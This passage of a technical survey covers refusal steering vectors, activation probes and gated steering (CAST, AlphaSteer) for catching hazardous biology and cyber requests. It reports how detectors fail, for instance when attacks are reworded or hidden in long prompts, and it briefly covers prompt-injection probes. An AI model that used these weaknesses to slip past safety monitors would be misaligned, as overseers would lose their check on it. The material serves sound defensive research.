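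They suggest that selective control would probably have to act on the later stage, but they did not test this. That stage doesn't look promising for choosing which requests to refuse, since on their account the refusal is already determined by then. Late layers are also harder to steer without garbling the text. Khindkar and Povarova found that vectors added at layers 25, 28 and 31 of Gemma's 42 layers garbled it at lower strengths than vectors added at layer 20.

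### Topic, harmfulness and the decision to refuse

A direction computed from hazardous biology prompts could encode the subject of biology, the fact that the requests are harmful, or the model's decision to refuse them. These often go together, but they can come apart:

| Request | Topic | Harmful? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a virus more dangerous | Biology | Yes | Refusal |
| Grow a virus for a live vaccine | Biology | No | False refusal |
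| Write an exploit for a criminal, worded adversarially | Cyber | Yes | Harmful answer |
| Patch a flaw | Cyber | No | Useful answer |

Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of a topic part $t$, a harmfulness part $m$ and a refusal part $f$, and that everyday harmless prompts have none of the three. What the difference-in-means vector contains then depends on which prompts the defender subtracts:

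$$\text{hazardous biology} - \text{everyday prompts} = t_{\text{bio}} + m + f$$

$$\text{hazardous biology} - \text{harmless biology} = m + f$$

If all the parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the first kind of subtraction gives a biology vector and a cyber vector with a cosine of 2/3. These vectors differ only in topic, but an operator might take them for separate refusal directions. The second kind gives the same vector in both domains. Real activations don't fit these assumptions so neatly, and harm in biology may well have a component of its own. But a low cosine between the two vectors would not by itself show that the model refuses biology and cyber requests in different ways.

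*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests whether topic could explain its results. A language model labelled the prompts by subject, and every refusal category spanned many of the 18 subjects. The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests for something the model can't do, steering with the new direction made Gemma cite its limitations in 26 of 50 responses, compared with 6 without steering. Three other rewrites produced smaller shifts and two produced none. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. That conclusion may not carry over to biology, because their categories mix subjects, which averages topic out. Hazardous biology prompts all share one subject, so topic cancels only if the harmless prompts are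 about biology too.

Harmfulness and refusal are also separable. Zhao and colleagues located the two at different tokens and, according to Khindkar and Povarova, found that steering along each affects behaviour differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also compared benign prompts that a model wrongly refused with benign prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. The usual vector therefore seems to encode a good deal about harmfulness and relatively little that is common to all refusals. The 0.10 estimate is rough, because the false-refusal direction varied more from sample to sample and a comparison with another dataset gave 0.39. If false refusals are represented differently from justified ones inside the model, a classifier could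 use the difference to prevent some false refusals.

An exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace looked at different kinds of harm rather than different kinds of refusal. They computed directions for seven harm categories in Olmo 3 7B, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category, and tracked them through 39 stages of the model's training. The categories again did not include biology or cybersecurity. LessWrong's automated screening rejected their post under a rule against work written or edited with language models, so its results warrant more caution than those of the papers.

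All seven directions partly overlapped with a general harmfulness direction. The directions for violence, financial crime, other non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons were close to one another, while the privacy direction was farther away. Some of this pattern appeared before training, when the network could not have learned anything about harm, so the directions must have differed partly because the prompts used different words.

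Vocabulary also made the directions look better at detecting harm than they were. Maruyama and Pace measured detection by the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Near the start of training, this measure was already above about 0.9. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts, but by the end of training it was high on the reworded prompts too. The finished model therefore represents more than vocabulary. Still, biology and cybersecurity have distinctive technical terms, and a direction for either could easily depend on them.

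Maruyama and Pace also used the directions to steer the finished model. Without steering, it refused about 32% of a mix of harmful and benign prompts. Pushing its activations towards harmfulness raised this rate to nearly 100% in some cases, while pushing them the other way lowered it only modestly. Representing a request as harmful therefore seems to contribute to refusal without fully determining it.

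### What follows for the design

These results don't rule out a refusal vector that works only on biology. None of the five studies built separate vectors from hazardous biology and hazardous cyber requests and tested each on both domains. A convincing test would compute each vector by contrasting hazardous requests with harmless ones from the same domain, then measure refusals of both kinds of request in both domains, with steering weak enough that the model still answers some of them. If the biology vector increased refusals of hazardous cyber requests as much as hazardous biology requests, it would not be selective for biology.

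Until somebody shows otherwise, the safer assumption is that a refusal vector mostly controls how readily a model refuses, and that the choice of domain has to come from a gate. An operator could then use one refusal vector $r$ for both domains:

$$h' = h + (g_{\text{bio}}\lambda_{\text{bio}} + g_{\text{cyber}}\lambda_{\text{cyber}})\, r$$

Here $g_{\text{bio}}$ is 1 if the gate classifies the request as hazardous biology and 0 otherwise, and $g_{\text{cyber}}$ does the same for cyber requests. When both are 0, the activations don't change, so an error in the vector can't affect unrelated requests. The two strengths can differ, and either may have to be fairly high, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that technical hazard questions align only weakly with a general refusal direction.

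Separate vectors could still be useful for wording refusals, for example to make a model cite biosafety in one domain and authorisation in the other. But steering can make a model give false reasons. When Khindkar and Povarova amplified internal features associated with harmful content, Gemma refused 8 of 50 everyday questions, and in one case called learning a language "potentially dangerous". An operator who needs an accurate explanation, such as how a verified researcher can get access, would do better to write it and have the software display it.

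Training might also create the separate controls that ordinary models seem to lack. According to Khindkar and Povarova, Alagharu and colleagues fine-tuned models with special tokens for different categories of refusal. They obtained separable directions and used them to control several categories. The drawback is that the defender has to train the model.

A gate for biology can't rely on topic alone, or it would block almost all biology requests, as Anthropic first did with Fable 5. It has to separate hazardous biology requests from harmless ones, and the general refusal direction probably does that poorly.

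## Recognising hazardous requests from activations

A gate needs a score that is high for hazardous biology and cyber requests and low for everything else. Developers get this score by training a probe on labelled examples from the domain they care about. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of such probes for biology and other routes to mass-casualty weapons, and Google DeepMind published one for cyber attacks.

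### From activations to a decision

A linear probe multiplies every number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For the activation $x_t$ at token $t$, the score is

$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimated probability of harm. To train the probe, the developer takes prompts labelled hazardous or harmless and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels as well as possible. The main model's weights don't change.

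Suppose again that each activation has two numbers, and that training produced $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = -3$. A token with activation (2, 2) scores 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.95. A token with activation (1, 0.5) scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which becomes about 0.27.

A request has many tokens, so the developer has to combine their scores into one. Averaging limits the effect of any single odd token. Taking the maximum catches a brief hazardous passage, but one odd token can then cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average.

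The software flags a request if its pooled score exceeds a threshold. Suppose four hazardous biology requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.35, and four harmless ones score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Hazardous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold classifies all eight requests correctly, because one harmless request scores higher than two hazardous ones. Fixing this would require a better probe.

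Hazardous requests are rare in real traffic. If 100 requests in a million are hazardous and a probe flags 1% of the harmless ones, the operator gets about 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 correct flags. Developers therefore tend to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic first, then measure how many hazardous requests the probe still catches.

Any detector with a threshold, whether or not it is a probe, trades missed hazards against false alarms. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic chose to miss fewer hazards and accept more false alarms. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger than for earlier models. The margin includes a large fraction of what Anthropic considers low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

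### Anthropic's probe for weapons-related requests

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a linear probe that reads the activations of the model it protects. The probe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the request together with the answer so far, because some answers look harmless when read without the request.

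For each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. The attack success rate with this probe was about 1.4%, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

The probe must produce a score at every token while the model is writing, but each training exchange has only one label. Many exchanges labelled harmful open with harmless text, and a standard training loss penalises the probe for scoring that text as harmless. Since the same opening could also begin a harmless exchange, the probe's scores there drift towards 50%.

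Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss so that tokens with high scores count most. At the setting they used, a token that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe needs to score high only where the harm appears in a harmful exchange, but the loss penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless one, which suits a system where a single flag stops the answer. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token would not mark the whole exchange as harmful. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it further.

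For a fair comparison, each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The detectors were then tested on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, people who try to break a safeguard to test it. The probe did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. These results may slightly overstate how well the detectors work, because an exchange counted as blocked if the detector flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer.

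The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, although Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many more. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary chats can hide a high rate for scientists. If one chat in a hundred were about biology and all the false alarms fell on those chats, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean flagging 10% of biology chats.

The probe's great advantage is that it needs little computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

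In the production version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This works better than either detector alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe's threshold can be low because a flag from it leads only to a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%.

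Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%. It also compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate systems without a probe refused less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%). The probe clearly reduced computation, since the final system needs about an eighth as much as the less demanding intermediate one.

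The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret, because red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system's rate was 0.005 per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the rebuilt original. At the original's rate, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, and at the intermediate systems' rate about two, so one is too few to distinguish the final system from the intermediate ones. Better evidence that a probe adds robustness comes from the test on stored exchanges, where combining the probe with the Haiku classifier clearly beat either alone.

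### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long prompts

Cyber requests may come with a whole codebase attached. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to flag cyber attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes use only the prompt's activations at one layer in the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues trained them on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on several other kinds of prompt, including harmless ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

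A probe that averages over all tokens can miss a short hazardous request in a long prompt. For example, if the request's four tokens score −1, 3, 4 and 2, their average is 2, which is above a threshold of 0. If the prompt also contains 96 tokens of ordinary code that score −2 each, the average drops to −1.84. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, so they could in principle ignore the code. But the weights have to sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so a very large number of ordinary tokens can still take up most of the weight.

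Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains one. One design that used the maximum caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. For one of the probe's ten heads, each with its own learned weights, the score is

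$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight it gets. Text outside the window can't dilute a hazardous passage, and a single odd token has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

The table compares this probe with two older designs and with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request. Lower values are better throughout.

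| Error | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
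| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automatically reworded attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The older probes did acceptably on short attacks but missed nearly all long ones, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would not have noticed. Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations no longer fit in the hardware's fast memory.

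The false alarms on security prompts partly result from how Kramár and colleagues weighted errors when setting the thresholds. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless security prompt. They reason that almost nobody should be blocked while doing unrelated work, but that an occasional block on a security question is acceptable. They had initially given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With the lower weight, the selected design flagged 2.0% of harmless security prompts instead of 6.7%, but missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

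Like Anthropic, they combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, the software flags those above the upper one, and the language model classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, fewer than 10% of prompts were sent to it. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

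In Google DeepMind's cascade, a high enough probe score flags a prompt without any further check. Anthropic's cascade runs a second check on every exchange the probe flags, so a virologist who asks an alarming but legitimate question may still get an answer.

### What the two studies leave open

Neither study tested the combination that looks most promising, which is reading every layer of very long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that reading every layer helps, but they cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts close to a million tokens long, but their probes read a single layer, which they list as a limitation. The combination would also be laborious to develop, because the activations to store or recompute grow with both the number of layers and the length of the text.

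The studies also differ in whether they apply the probe to the prompt alone or to the whole exchange. Probing the prompt alone can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can miss harm that becomes apparent only in the answer. Probing the whole exchange can catch that harm, though the user may already have received part of the answer.

The error rates don't show which company has the better probe, because Anthropic measured false alarms on general conversations and Google DeepMind measured them on coding prompts, and the attacks differed. Cyber may also be the harder domain. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble valuable defensive requests and, to some extent, ordinary coding requests.

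Adversarial wording remains a problem for both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's systems. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had reworded, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic's system did better in the company's own tests, but it also used a second classifier.

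False alarms on legitimate experts may be easier to reduce, because they depend heavily on the training examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes for prompt injection, in which material that a model processes, such as an email, contains instructions meant to hijack it. A standard probe flagged 80% of "clean twins", harmless counterparts of the attacks, and 98% of harmless look-alikes, evidently because it had learned to recognise the kind of conversation in which attacks occurred. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications seen in training, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. In new applications, false alarms on twins fell less, from 57% to 22%.

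The equivalent for biology would be to pair each hazardous request with a harmless one about the same pathogen and technique. Experts would have to write these pairs and decide exactly where the line falls between vaccine work and weapons work, because a probe learns the distinction from their labels.

### From a score to a refusal

A probe only reads activations, so the model's answer stays the same unless the operator uses the probe's score to trigger an action, such as blocking the exchange, handing it to a less capable model or switching on a steering vector. For example, Anthropic added six probes for cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Cyber Security News reported. These probes flag suspicious activity. Anthropic said it might also block such activity in real time, which it expected to cause friction for legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new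 model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

The probe's weights point from harmless towards hazardous, but they may not work as a steering vector, because a direction that predicts a behaviour doesn't necessarily control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found this with hallucination, where a model states something false as fact. Probes could detect hallucinations from activations, but attempts to correct them by steering failed in all seven models tested. Refusal is easier to steer than truthfulness, so the result may not carry over. Still, it is safer to use the probe only to trigger steering, and a tested refusal vector to produce the refusal.

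Steering can also interfere with the probe. Steering at layer 15 changes the activations in every later layer, including those that an all-layer probe reads. A threshold calibrated on the unsteered model may then be wrong for the rest of the answer. The operator can avoid this by reading the probe below the steering layer, or by making the decision once, before steering begins.

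## Adding the refusal vector only to hazardous requests

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) compares the model's activations with a stored vector while the model processes a prompt. The result determines whether CAST adds a refusal vector during the answer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, and later papers on gated steering often use it as a baseline.

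### Two vectors and a threshold

CAST needs a behaviour vector, which produces the refusal, and a condition vector, which marks the class of prompts to refuse.

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca with each of 100 pairs of typical response openings, one refusing and one complying. This gave 10,000 contrasts, such as "Explain dark matter" followed by "Sorry I can't" and the same instruction followed by "Sure! Let me". They recorded activations only at the opening words. Because both halves of a contrast contain the same harmless instruction, the vector should encode refusing and very little about subject or harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues' vector encodes both refusing and harmfulness.

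Lee and colleagues also used principal component analysis instead of subtracting one average from the other. For each layer, they centred the activations and took the direction of greatest variation as the vector. This works if the difference between refusing and complying is the largest difference in the data.

Lee and colleagues built the condition vector in the same way, but from prompts without answers, averaging over all of each prompt's tokens. For a general "harmful" condition, they had a language model write 90 prompts in each of 45 harm categories, and they paired each of the 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction. They warn that averaging over all tokens could introduce a bias from prompt length. It could also dilute a short hazardous request inside a long prompt, as happened with Google DeepMind's averaging probe.

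When a prompt arrives, the software takes the activation $h$ at one chosen layer and projects it onto the condition vector $c$, which keeps only the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. It then measures the cosine similarity between $h$ and that projection. In the simplest version, the gate opens if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$h' = h + f\,\lambda v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

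Here $v$ is the behaviour vector and $\lambda$ its strength. A little algebra shows that

$$\cos(h, \text{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{|h|\,|c|}$$

which is the ordinary cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$ without its sign. The similarity therefore shows how closely an activation lines up with the condition vector, but not whether it points the same way or the opposite way. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also applied a non-linear function to the projection, which changes the numbers somewhat.)

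Harmful prompts can have either higher or lower similarity than harmless ones, so the method searches over layers, thresholds and both directions of comparison for the combination that best separates the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best combination was to check layer 7 and add the refusal vector when the similarity fell below 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness condition in another model, Zephyr, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. A defender therefore has to repeat the search for each model, though most of Lee and colleagues' experiments took less than an hour.

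The software checks the condition only once, on the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the behaviour vector at several layers for every token of the answer.

### A rule for biology and cyber

A defender can join several conditions with "or", each with its own vector and threshold. The rule "if hazardous biology or offensive cyber, then refuse" becomes

$$f = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \cos(h, \text{proj}_{\text{bio}} h) > \theta_{\text{bio}} \;\text{ or }\; \cos(h, \text{proj}_{\text{cyber}} h) > \theta_{\text{cyber}}$$

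and $f = 0$ otherwise. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that activations have three numbers, that the biology condition vector is (1, 0, 0), that the cyber one is (0, 1, 0), and that both thresholds are 0.75. The similarity to the biology vector is then the first number divided by the length of the activation. For (6, 2, 3), which has length 7, it is 6/7, or 0.86.

| Request | Activation | Biology similarity | Cyber similarity | Gate |
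|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a virus more dangerous | (6, 2, 3) | 0.86 | 0.29 | Open |
| Write an exploit for a criminal | (2, 6, 3) | 0.29 | 0.86 | Open |
| Grow a virus for a live vaccine | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 | Closed |
| Patch a flaw | (1, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.67 | Closed |
| List the benefits of yoga | (2, 3, 6) | 0.29 | 0.43 | Closed |

The software adds the refusal vector to the first two requests and leaves the others unchanged, so the operator can steer strongly without making the model refuse to discuss yoga. As with a probe, though, choosing the thresholds involves a tradeoff between missed hazards and false alarms. At 0.6, the software would also add the vector to the vaccine question and the patch request, and at 0.9 it would not add it to any request in the table.

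### How well CAST separates harmful from harmless

Lee and colleagues tested the general "harmful" condition on seven models, using 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives refusal rates in percent, with harmful prompts before the slash and harmless ones after it.

| Model | Unsteered | Always steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
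| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Danube 3 | 46 / 1 | 77 / 46 | 70 / 2 |
| OLMo | 53 / 5 | 93 / 90 | 86 / 6 |
| Zephyr | 36 / 0 | 99 / 95 | 88 / 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 / 3 | 84 / 81 | 87 / 3 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 / 2 | 99 / 99 | 83 / 3 |

On average, constant steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 85%. With the gate, the models refused 84% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones.

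The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so this was an easy test. Two later studies tried CAST on other kinds of harmless prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Unsteered, the models solved 79% to 96% of the problems. With CAST they solved none, apparently because the gate misclassified maths problems as malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that the gate for Llama-3.1-8B put many maths questions on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. CAST reduced the model's GSM8K accuracy from 74.6% to 0.4%.

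Both studies proposed rival methods and had to reimplement CAST themselves, so they may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would. The failure is still plausible, because the search picks a threshold that separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions and doesn't control which side other kinds of prompts fall on. An operator should therefore include ordinary coding, maths and science prompts among the harmless examples, even if the gate is meant only for biology and cyber requests.

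Lee and colleagues also built gates for single categories. They rewrote 1,300 everyday prompts to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health consultation, then trained a condition vector to distinguish each category from the other four and from the original prompts. Their charts of refusals by category show that a rule for one category can make a model selectively refuse that category. Rules joined by "or" also worked. With these rules, Llama 3.1 refused legal and health questions in addition to the crime planning and hate speech it already refused, and it still answered everyday prompts. Rules that added refusals in some categories and removed them in others tended to interfere with one another.

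These gates had to recognise a kind of content, not separate hazardous requests from harmless ones on the same subject. A related experiment suggests that separating them would be harder. Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison so that a model refused everything outside one category. The reversed rule extended to categories not used in training, such as malware. It worked better the further the permitted category was in meaning from everything else; for example, it worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions. Vaccine work and weapons work are presumably much closer in meaning than any of these categories are to one another.

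### A matrix that computes its own steering vector

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It replaces the fixed refusal vector with one that it computes from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Here $\Delta$ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Sheng and colleagues choose it so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. If this works, the same formula has little effect on the model's answer to a yoga question but makes the model refuse a hazardous request.

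The defender first records the last-token activations of many benign prompts. These activations have large components in some directions and almost none in others. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation $h$ that lies in the directions where benign activations have almost no component, so $Ph$ is nearly zero for a benign prompt. The directions in which the benign activations have no component at all form their null space. Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues choose a percentage of directions, those with the smallest components, and treat them as the null space.

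The defender then looks for a second matrix, $\tilde\Delta$, that turns what remains of each malicious activation into the refusal vector. With the malicious activations as the columns of $H_m$ and copies of $r$ as the columns of $R$, the problem is

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta} \; \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \alpha \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert$$

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the refusal vector. The second penalises large matrices, which would fit the training prompts too closely, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The solution has an exact formula, so the defender can compute it without iterative training. The final matrix is $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

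Suppose again that activations have two numbers and that the refusal vector is (3, 4). The benign activations are (2, 0) and (4, 0), so they use only the first number, and $P$ deletes it. The malicious activations are (3, 2) and (1, 2). Ignoring the penalty on large matrices, the solution is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

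The matrix maps the malicious activation (3, 2) to (1.5 × 2, 2 × 2) = (3, 4), the full refusal vector. It maps (1, 2) to the same vector. It maps the benign activation (4, 0) to (0, 0), so steering doesn't change that activation at any strength.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They worded 100 harmful questions in seven adversarial ways and counted how often the defence held. They also measured how often the models answered the safe questions in XSTest and how many GSM8K problems they solved. The averages over the three models are:

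| Steering | Adversarial attempts that failed | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% | 85% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 27% | 22% |
| CAST | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 96% | 89% | 86% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of constant steering with almost no side effects in these tests. It did worst against one type of adversarial wording in Llama, where the defence worked only 63% of the time. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on reasoning models or larger models.

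### Legitimate questions that look hazardous to the model

XSTest mostly contains questions that sound dangerous but mean something else, such as how to "kill" a computer process. But a legitimate virology question can have the same meaning as a hazardous one, including the same organism and technique. In the two-number example, the legitimate question might have an activation of (3, 1.8), close to the hazardous request's (3, 2). A fourth request, hazardous but innocuously worded, could have an activation of (3, 1).

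| Request | Activation | Vector added | Share of the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% |
| Hazardous, innocuous wording | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) | 50% |
| Legitimate virology question | (3, 1.8) | (2.7, 3.6) | 90% |
| Hazardous, plain wording | (3, 2) | (3, 4) | 100% |

The legitimate question gets almost the full refusal vector, which is more than one of the hazardous requests gets. As with constant steering, no choice of $\lambda$ can reverse that order. A gate with a threshold between 1.8 and 2 would leave the legitimate question unsteered, but it would also miss the innocuously worded hazardous request, which scores 1.

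Adding the virology question to the benign examples, the obvious remedy, disables the method in two dimensions, because only a matrix of zeros maps both (4, 0) and (3, 1.8) to zero, and that matrix never produces a refusal. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so there may still be a direction in which the hazardous request has a component and the legitimate one doesn't. But the matrix must then turn the small difference between the two activations into the refusal vector. In the example, that difference has length 0.2 and the refusal vector has length 5, so the matrix would have to magnify the difference 25 times. It would equally magnify accidental differences along the same direction, such as those due to phrasing. The penalty on large matrices also discourages such a solution.

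The central difficulty for dual-use requests is that a gate's false alarms will tend to fall on biologists and security professionals, because their requests are closest to the hazardous ones.

Studies of real models have found this kind of crowding near the boundary, though not specifically in biology. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested a gate on harmful and harmless prompts in less widely used languages. The harmless prompts that the model newly refused were closer to the gate's boundary than those it still answered, and the harmful prompts that it failed to refuse were closer than those the gate had corrected.

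Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, note that the activation at the last token of a safe request may be indistinguishable from that of an unsafe one, because a cautious model is already about to refuse both. They therefore add a word such as "Sure" after the request and measure how the activation changes. The change should point towards a helpful answer if the request is safe and towards harm if it is unsafe. The gate compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests, then steers the model towards refusal if the two are similar and away from it otherwise.

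On four Llama 2 and Vicuna models, this lowered false refusals by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 points on OKTest, a similar test. Refusals of the unsafe questions in XSTest fell slightly, from about 96% to 93%. So a better choice of activation can separate some requests that look alike at the last token.

### Testing the neighbourhood of a harmful request

A test for this problem needs harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 400 cases in which a model had given a usable answer to a harmful request, 50 for each of eight open models. About 36% of the cases concern cyber, 38.5% weapons, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

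A language model wrote 29 variations of each harmful request. Nineteen keep the harmful purpose but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five use the same structure to ask for something harmless, and five reuse the request's most alarming words in a harmless question. A good correction should make the steered model refuse the original request and its 19 harmful variations while still answering the 10 harmless ones. A classifier labelled which responses were refusals, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample.

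Canesse and colleagues compared constant steering with CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strengths of two vectors to each prompt, one pushing towards refusal and one counteracting it. The averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are:

| Steering | Harmful request and variants refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| Constant | 90.2% | 51.5% |
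| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |

All the methods generalized well beyond the exact wording of the original request. Conditional steering also avoided most of the damage done by constant steering, but it still made the models refuse 10% to 20% of harmless requests that resembled hazardous ones, compared with less than 2% without steering. In the paper that introduced CAST, the method caused refusals on only about 4% of harmless prompts, but those prompts were everyday instructions.

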